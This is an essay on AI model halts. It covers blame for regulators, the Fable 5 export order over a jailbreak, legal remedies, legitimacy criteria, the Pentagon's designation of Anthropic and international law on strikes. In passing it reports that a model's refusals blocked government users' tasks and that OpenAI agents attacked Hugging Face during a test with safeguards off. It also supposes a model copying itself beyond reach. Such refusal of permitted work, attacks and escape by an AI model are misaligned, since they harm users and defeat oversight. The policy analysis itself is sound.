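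Elish's cases show that this happens but not how often it does. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to allocate blame for fatal crashes in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

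At an AI company, the person in this position is often an employee on call. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and had not run its existing monitors on that test, but it would still be easy to blame the staff. OpenAI's new rule tells staff to pause when in doubt. This protects those who pause too readily, provided managers don't punish false alarms.

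### What drug regulators do under blame

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced similar incentives for decades. When it approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and doctors can often trace their injuries to the drug, but people who die because it delayed a good drug die of a disease they already had. In 1974, the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

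Individual officials feel this pressure too. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in 1982, later wrote that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when reviews usually took about two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were good but refused to sign, because such a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller is a long-standing critic of the agency, so his story illustrates the pressure but isn't evidence of how most supervisors behaved.

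American law keeps a new drug off the market until the FDA approves it, whereas a developer can release an AI model without permission. Officials who want to avoid blame could therefore keep a good drug from patients but leave a dangerous model running.

A decision about a drug already on sale is a closer comparison for an AI halt. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market until its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004. Two months later, FDA scientist David Graham told the Senate that Vioxx had caused an estimated 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Senators criticised the FDA for not acting sooner. Waiting had not protected the agency from blame, because trial data allowed people to estimate the harm and attribute it to one drug.

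Officials can also face pressure to reverse a halt. In February 2005, the makers of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Other patients knew what they had lost and told the FDA that they would accept the risk. The agency allowed sales to resume in 2006 with strict monitoring. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient organisations and more news coverage. By analogy, officials may restore a popular companion chatbot sooner than an obscure tool that a few clinics depend on.

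### When blame favours a halt

Blame can also push an official to halt a model too readily. In the earlier invented case, a system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose an official who leaves it running is certain to be dismissed if the disaster happens, so waiting carries a 2% risk of dismissal. If one false alarm in 20 leads to dismissal, halting the system carries a risk of about 4.9%, and a self-interested official waits. If only one false alarm in 100 leads to dismissal, that risk falls to about 1%, and the official halts the system.

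Neither choice depends on whether the halt is worthwhile. In the original example, the halt was worthwhile if half the harm would have happened anyway through substitutes, but not if four fifths would have. The official's risk of dismissal is the same in both cases, as long as nobody blames them for a criminal attack that uses a different model. Officials therefore have a reason to order halts that achieve little.

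A written warning gives an official more reason to order a halt, because investigators can later prove that the official received it. Before the Fable 5 order, Amazon and at least five other companies had called senior members of the administration, according to Axios. If officials had done nothing and someone had then used the model to attack a bank, Congress would have asked about those calls. The prospect of those questions may have influenced the decision, though no official has said so.

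### Whom people under sanctions blame

When one government imposes sanctions on another to make it stop an AI developer, the people who suffer can blame either government. Governments under sanctions usually encourage them to blame the foreign one. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, argued in 1967 that sanctions on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had united the white minority behind its government instead of dividing that minority.

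Later research gives a more mixed picture. In survey experiments in Russia, published in 2019, Timothy Frye told some respondents about Western sanctions and compared their answers with other respondents' answers. He found no rally behind the government, and some groups supported it less. Respondents also thought less of the countries imposing the sanctions, so people could blame both sides. Russia's annexation of Crimea, the reason for the sanctions, affected opinions more than the sanctions did.

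Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit found a clearer backlash in Israel after the European Union decided in 2015 to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Support for hardline policies and hostility to Europe both rose. In an accompanying experiment, Israelis favoured concessions only if a country they saw as a key ally imposed a complete boycott.

Whom people blame also depends on what the poll asks. In a Gallup poll in Iran in late 2012, 47% held the United States most responsible for the sanctions, and 10% held their own government most responsible. In a University of Maryland survey published in 2018, 63% of Iranians said that domestic mismanagement and corruption hurt the economy most, and 32% named foreign sanctions and pressure. People can blame the United States for the sanctions and still blame their own leaders for most of their poverty. Polls under an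 authoritarian government may also understate criticism of it.

If these results carry over to AI, sanctions are most likely to rally people behind a developer they see as a national achievement, especially if the demand comes from a rival and the evidence stays secret. Support for the developer would probably be weaker if its model had harmed people at home. Nobody has tested this, because no government has yet sanctioned a whole country over a deployed model.

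### Blame for the Fable 5 shutdown

After the Fable 5 order, critics blamed the company that made the model, the investor that reported the flaw and the government that acted on it.

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), criticises Anthropic for advertising its models as exceptionally dangerous and then dismissing the jailbreak on the grounds that other public models could match what it exposed. Both claims can be true if the jailbreak exposed only a small part of what the model could do. But a company that stresses its product's dangers should expect officials to take a reported flaw seriously.

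Amazon attracted suspicion because it was a major investor in Anthropic and had also reported the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". The article reports that Andy Jassy raised the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models. If this is accurate, he was hardly asking for an order against Anthropic alone. However, the account relies on sources familiar with Amazon, which had an interest in playing down its part.

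Amazon's call may also have mattered less than it seems. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. If the agency would have secured the controls anyway, the call mainly affected the timing of the order.

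Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the administration, according to an AFP report in Japan Today. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said a functioning administration would have asked for more testing or safeguards before the release. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, accused the order's defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely criticised AI regulation under President Biden. Some supporters of export controls on AI also objected. One of them, Jimmy Goodrich, called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped Anthropic's British and Canadian staff from doing their research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

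Some critics also suspected that the export order was revenge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Mishcon de Reya notes that a federal judge blocked that measure and found that it appeared designed to punish Anthropic. This makes a political motive for the order plausible but doesn't prove one, since officials could have both distrusted Anthropic and sincerely feared the jailbreak.

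Anthropic's public comments softened as it negotiated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it apologised to customers, called the order a misunderstanding, and said the process had not been fair or transparent. Less than two weeks later, when reporters asked about the Legion lawsuit, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for helping to resolve the matter. A developer that needs a regulator's permission to reopen has little to gain from blaming the regulator, so such remarks are a poor guide to what it thinks.

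Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public whom it blamed. The closest evidence is Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults conducted in the second half of June, during the dispute. When asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half favoured neither. In the same survey, 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a risky system, though people who support that power can still blame officials for how they used it.

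In a February poll about the Pentagon dispute, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 57% of the Democrats who knew about it called the penalties on Anthropic government overreach, compared with 39% of Republicans. Party loyalty probably influenced these answers. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

### Compensation after a false alarm

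A developer would struggle to make the US government pay for a mistaken halt. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some kinds of negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, even if officials abused their discretion. In March 1989, the FDA found traces of cyanide in two Chilean grapes after an anonymous threat and held up fruit from Chile for several days. Growers and importers lost heavily and sued, arguing that the laboratory had botched its tests. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1995 because the losses came from the commissioner's decision to hold up the fruit, which was a policy judgement. A decision to stop a model over a reported jailbreak would probably get the same protection.

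The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts rarely treat a temporary restriction as a taking. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Fable 5 was offline for only 19 days.

Customers have an even weaker claim. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, including steel that another firm, Omnia, had a valuable contract to buy. In 1923, the Supreme Court refused Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but Omnia's claim failed even though it also had a contract.

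Legion asked the court to cancel the order, which avoids the problem of compensation, but a court usually has nothing left to cancel once the government lifts an order. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal about refused export licences for defence goods for this reason, after the State Department had ended its policy of refusing them. Legion dropped its suit once access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted by her firm, Spencer Fane, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

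Suing officials personally is no easier. When someone sues a federal employee for negligence on the job, the law normally makes the government the defendant instead, and the government can rely on its own immunity. Officials can in principle be personally liable for violating the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow such claims in new areas, particularly national security.

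The European Union can owe damages if one of its institutions commits a sufficiently serious breach of the law that directly causes a loss, but this is hard to prove. In 2013, the European Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying a competitor. The EU's courts later annulled the decision because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of its economic model. UPS claimed €1.7 billion, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS had not proved that this breach had caused its losses. A developer whose AI model the Commission wrongly withdrew would face the same test.

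### Whether an order protects the developer from its customers

Customers could try to recover their losses from the developer instead. Mishcon de Reya says that most contracts with AI providers contain broad terms that let the provider suspend a service to comply with regulation. American contract law gives providers some protection even without such terms. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code generally excuses a seller that can't deliver because it is obeying a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. Courts apply a similar principle to services.

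The protection has limits. The Fable 5 order restricted only foreign persons, so an American customer could argue that Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans. Anthropic would reply that it couldn't check customers' nationality and so had no other way to comply. That reply was strong in June 2026 because no developer had received such an order before. It will be weaker next time, because a developer that still can't check nationality will have ignored a known risk.

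A phone call from an official also protects a developer less than a written order. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 when officials first asked, customers could have said that it was not legally required to. Unless its contracts clearly allow a suspension for safety reasons, a developer may prefer to wait for a formal order, which leaves the model running for several more hours.

A valid excuse protects a company from liability for failing to provide a service, but it doesn't usually let the company keep the money customers paid for it. Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, according to a Forbes report relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Refunding a subscription doesn't compensate customers for business they lost.

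Customers therefore bear most of the cost of a false alarm. Governments sometimes compensate people for losses from mistaken or precautionary measures. During bird flu outbreaks, the US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for the birds it destroys but not for those that have already died, which gives farmers a reason to report an infection early. A similar scheme could cover part of the losses of developers that promptly report a dangerous flaw, and of their customers. It would shift some of the cost from a few firms to the public that the halt was meant to protect. The government would also have to pay for each false alarm, which could make officials more careful or more reluctant to act when the danger is real.

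## When a forced shutdown is legitimate

A forced shutdown is legitimate if whoever ordered it had a good enough reason, acted fairly and had the standing to decide for the people it affected. An action can be legitimate even if the law doesn't permit it. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without UN Security Council approval to stop attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, and an independent commission later called the war "illegal but legitimate". A legal shutdown can also be illegitimate. For example, a regulator could follow every step of a shutdown law to punish a company for its politics. Cloud companies, courts and foreign governments are also more likely to help with a shutdown they consider legitimate.

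### Six criteria from the debate on intervention

*The Responsibility to Protect*, a 2001 report by a commission set up by the Canadian government, proposed six criteria for military intervention to protect people from mass killing. The commission was responding to Kosovo and to Rwanda, where outsiders did almost nothing to stop the 1994 genocide. UN members endorsed the report's general idea in 2005 but did not adopt the criteria, so these are not law. The commission also wrote them for wars, and a two-week pause of a chatbot needs much less justification than an invasion. Still, anyone ordering a halt should be able to explain how it meets each criterion.

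Just cause meant large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or clearly likely. The danger from an AI system will usually be a prediction, and an alarming test result can be weak evidence for it. Suppose one model in 100 has a catastrophic flaw, and a test catches 90% of the flawed models but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 9 dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 15% chance of being dangerous. That is ample reason to pause the model until it can be tested again, but a poor reason to bomb another country. If the model then fails a second, independent test with the same error rates, the chance rises to 77%.

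Right intention means that the main purpose of a shutdown is to prevent harm. The commission accepted that governments have mixed motives and thought that acting with other countries was a useful check. Motives matter most when the evidence is weak. If a model is plainly killing people, even a government that dislikes its developer would be right to stop it. If the danger is a matter of judgement, that dislike may have swayed the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. They can at least check whether officials also act against a friendly company's model with the same flaw, and whether they lift the halt once the developer fixes the flaw.

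The commission's last-resort criterion allows governments to skip a milder measure if they have reasonable grounds for believing that it would fail. For an AI model, the milder measure is often to let the developer repair it or switch off one capability. Officials who don't know how quickly the danger will grow can't know how long they can safely wait for a repair.

The means must also be proportional, which the commission defined as the minimum scale, duration and intensity needed. Officials may not know what the minimum is. For example, if a jailbreak has exposed a model's hacking abilities and nobody has checked whether it also exposes knowledge of biological weapons, officials can't tell whether blocking security questions is enough. They could reasonably start with a broad halt, provided they narrow it as they learn more.

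Reasonable prospects of success are easier to judge, because they depend less on how dangerous the model is than on how many copies exist and who holds them. Trying to halt a widely downloaded open-weight model fails this test, however dangerous the model is. The commission also wanted some assurance that intervening would not do more harm than doing nothing, so it ruled out war against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council. For the same reason, bombing American or Chinese data centres would almost never qualify as legitimate.

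The commission considered the Security Council the right authority and asked its permanent members not to use their vetoes unless their vital interests were at stake. The United States and China, which both have a veto, would probably treat their leading AI developers as a vital interest. The commission suggested turning to the UN General Assembly or a regional organisation if the Council failed to act. Neither has technical staff who could assess a model, so they would rely on evidence from the government that wanted the halt or from the developer that opposed it.

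### Acting before a hearing

Within a country, due process normally requires the government to tell people what it plans to take from them and let them object before it acts. American courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing three things: the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which more procedure would reduce it, and the burden that procedure would place on the government.

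In an emergency, the government can order a shutdown first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1908, the US Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy food that inspectors believed was rotten, because the owner could sue later. In 1981, it upheld a law that let federal inspectors close dangerous coal mines immediately. Under that law, a mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days, and the closure order lapsed after 30 days unless officials had held a hearing. The mining law is a good template for AI because shutting down a model, unlike destroying food, is reversible.

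Warning the target can also defeat the purpose of acting. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case about Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives the example of a suspected terrorist group that could move its money before the government froze it. A hostile AI operator could similarly copy its model's weights before a shutdown. Officials have less reason to skip the hearing when a company is already cooperating and its model has been public for weeks.

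Even a short hearing can prevent a technical mistake. The court found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology worked and that the company could easily have corrected the misunderstanding. Officials would have time for a two-hour, on-the-record call with the developer's engineers in all but the fastest emergencies.

If officials act first, they should publish their reasons. After the Fable 5 order, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. If officials worry that this would help attackers, they could name the type of danger on the first day, give the details to the developer and a judge, and publish those details once the weakness is fixed.

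Prompt review by a judge limits how long a mistaken order can last, and so does an expiry date. An expiry date also means that officials have to act to keep an order in place, rather than to lift it. This matters because an official who lifts an order risks blame for whatever the model does next, but risks very little by leaving it in place. If the order lapses after 14 days, the official has to present fresh evidence to renew it.

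Equal treatment is the best protection against a shutdown ordered for a hidden purpose, which some critics suspected in the Fable 5 case. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, an order against only one company mainly punishes the company whose flaw someone happened to report. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues for a predictable process with known standards, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage. Capture would be harder if officials applied a published test to every model above a certain capability.

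### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred the company's Claude models from defence work. The power is meant to guard against sabotage and spying, but the Pentagon used it after Anthropic refused its contract terms. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, which is almost the opposite of a safety halt's purpose.

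American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those too. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. These threats were inconsistent because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

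Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic estimated this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

The government argues that an army can't depend on software that may refuse an order. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses that Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according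 to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The court in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Halting a model for every customer would have caused much wider harm.

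On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon's only justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. The memorandum mainly claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do so. A model in a Pentagon system doesn't change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

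On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on the other law, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a current overseas operation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

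The courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Anthropic couldn't alter a model the Pentagon was already using, but it could train the next one to refuse more requests. The Pentagon could test that next model and reject it. One refusal the government cited occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

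It is harder for the government to show that blacklisting Anthropic was a last resort. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied requires the Pentagon to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could have just stopped buying from the company, and that the government's lawyer replied that it had to act quickly. But Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon had also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

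The Pentagon had some reason to restrict contractors too, since refusing to buy Claude would not have removed it from their systems, but Hegseth's announcement went far beyond that. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

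In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let the government use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. A company could therefore lose government work for building a refusal into its model for safety reasons.

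The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon satisfied due process by promptly explaining the designation and letting Anthropic contest it afterwards. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority excused the lack of an earlier hearing because one would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If that summary is fair, the reasoning is worrying for AI halts generally, because a more determined official would have less obligation to hold a hearing first.

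On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work under one law but not the other.

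### The law on force between states

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. A government can still lawfully attack an AI data centre abroad if the host country consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the attack is self-defence. The Council can also order measures that don't involve force, including cutting a country's communications.

An AI treaty could include advance consent to strikes, but only from the countries that sign it. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, members would need another legal basis for bombing a data centre in a country that had not signed.

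Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments read this literally and say a state must wait for the attack. Others accept a strike to stop an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

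Using force to prevent a more distant danger has much less support. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. In 2002, before it invaded Iraq, the United States claimed a broader right to act against emerging threats. A UN panel rejected that claim in 2004 and said a state facing a non-imminent threat should take it to the Security Council.

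In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible view of imminence that also considers how likely and how serious the attack is, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. This view would help a government that feared a model was about to copy itself beyond anyone's reach. But a government that only feared losing the AI race could also use it, by claiming at any time that this was its last chance to act.

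Any claim of self-defence also requires an armed attack, actual or imminent. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count. For cyberattacks, the *Tallinn Manual* uses a test of scale and effects, so an operation that kills people or causes serious physical damage could qualify. The manual classes Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement over whether it was an armed attack. Running a dangerous AI model is no more an armed attack than owning missiles is. If a state used the model to crash another country's power grid and patients died, that would probably be an armed attack. The agents' attack on Hugging Face, which involved stolen credentials and no physical damage, falls far short.

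The victim's options are less clear if a private company's agents crashed the grid without any government's involvement. The United States and some of its allies claim that a state may use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks by a private group, and have used this claim to justify force against Islamic State in Syria. Other governments reject the doctrine. Even on the American view, the victim would have to show that the host country could not or would not switch the system off, which normally means asking that country first.

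Sabotage that falls short of force still generally violates the other country's sovereignty. A government could plead necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That plea might cover a cyber operation that disables one server, but it can't excuse aggression, so it would not cover a bombing raid.

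### Libya and the prospect of rescue

Insurance can make people less careful, a problem that economists call moral hazard. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2008 that humanitarian intervention has a similar effect. A weak group that expects foreign help may start a rebellion it could not win alone, and the government may massacre civilians before the help arrives. He based this argument mainly on Bosnia and Kosovo, where he interviewed leaders on the side that had hoped for rescue. He wanted outsiders to refuse help to armed rebels unless the government's retaliation was grossly disproportionate, and to do more for peaceful movements.

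Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in 2012 that rebellions and mass killings had not become more common as the idea of a "responsibility to protect" spread. Interventions are also so rare that few rebels can count on one, and people facing a brutal government often have stronger reasons to fight. Kuperman's interviews are good evidence that the hope of intervention influenced some leaders, but not that it causes many wars.

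The dispute over Libya concerns what interveners may do once they have permission. On 17 March 2011, as government forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of occupying the country. Ten members voted in favour, and five, including Russia and China, abstained. NATO bombed Libya until October, by which time the rebels had overthrown and killed the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

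Russia, China and others said the Council had authorised protecting civilians, not changing the government. The American, British and French leaders had argued in April that Libyans could not be safe while Gaddafi stayed in power. Their argument is hard to dismiss, but it made a limited mandate nearly unlimited. Later that year, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and Russia cited Libya as a reason. Similarly, if governments were given permission to stop one AI model and used it to dismantle a country's whole AI industry, they would find it harder to get permission again.

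Kuperman estimated in 2013 that NATO's intervention in Libya made the war about six times longer and increased deaths at least sevenfold, because the government had been close to defeating the rebels. The estimate assumes that Gaddafi would not have carried out a massacre in Benghazi. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not support fears of a massacre. Defenders of the intervention reply that Gaddafi had promised to show the rebels no mercy, and that far more people died in Syria, where NATO did not intervene against the government. Libya fell into a second civil war in 2014, which critics blame on the intervention and defenders blame on the lack of help afterwards.

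Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. North Korea's government said in 2011 that his fate showed the danger of such deals. A state that agreed to shut down an AI system under threat would want to know that it wouldn't be attacked anyway once the system was gone.

### How developers might respond to expected halts

Kuperman's argument applies only loosely to AI developers. Rebels want outsiders to intervene, whereas a developer loses money from a halt. A developer might take more risks if it trusted the government to stop a bad model in time, particularly if the government also paid compensation. But it would mainly want to avoid a halt, which it could do by making its model safer, hiding incidents, moving abroad or releasing the weights before anyone could stop it.

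Nobody seems to have documented an AI developer releasing weights to escape a halt, but the programmer Phil Zimmermann did something similar with encryption in 1991. When a US Senate bill threatened to give the government access to private communications, he published his encryption program, PGP, free of charge before the bill could pass. The bill failed, and copies of PGP soon spread around the world. A company that earns billions of dollars from a secret model would lose most of its advantage by publishing it, but a small laboratory, or an employee who believed the halt was political, would have less to lose.

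Moving is easier for some companies than for others. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. The next day, Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, whose governor had invited them. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg there 15 months later. An AI company can't move a large data centre the way Uber moved its cars, and moving its headquarters won't help if the law applies wherever it has customers, as the EU's does. But it could build its next data centre in a more permissive country.

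The evidence that companies hide incidents from regulators is stronger. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to keep quiet, and a jury later convicted its security chief of obstructing the investigation. The nearest case in AI is Cruise, which California accused of withholding crash footage. Cruise disputed the accusation. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep it secret.

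Aviation regulators found that people report more when reporting doesn't lead to punishment. After Denmark protected air traffic controllers who promptly reported their own mistakes, the number of reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year. Most of those incidents had presumably been happening all along. Lawmakers could waive fines for AI developers that promptly report a dangerous flaw. But they couldn't promise to leave the model running, and a developer may fear losing the model more than the fine.
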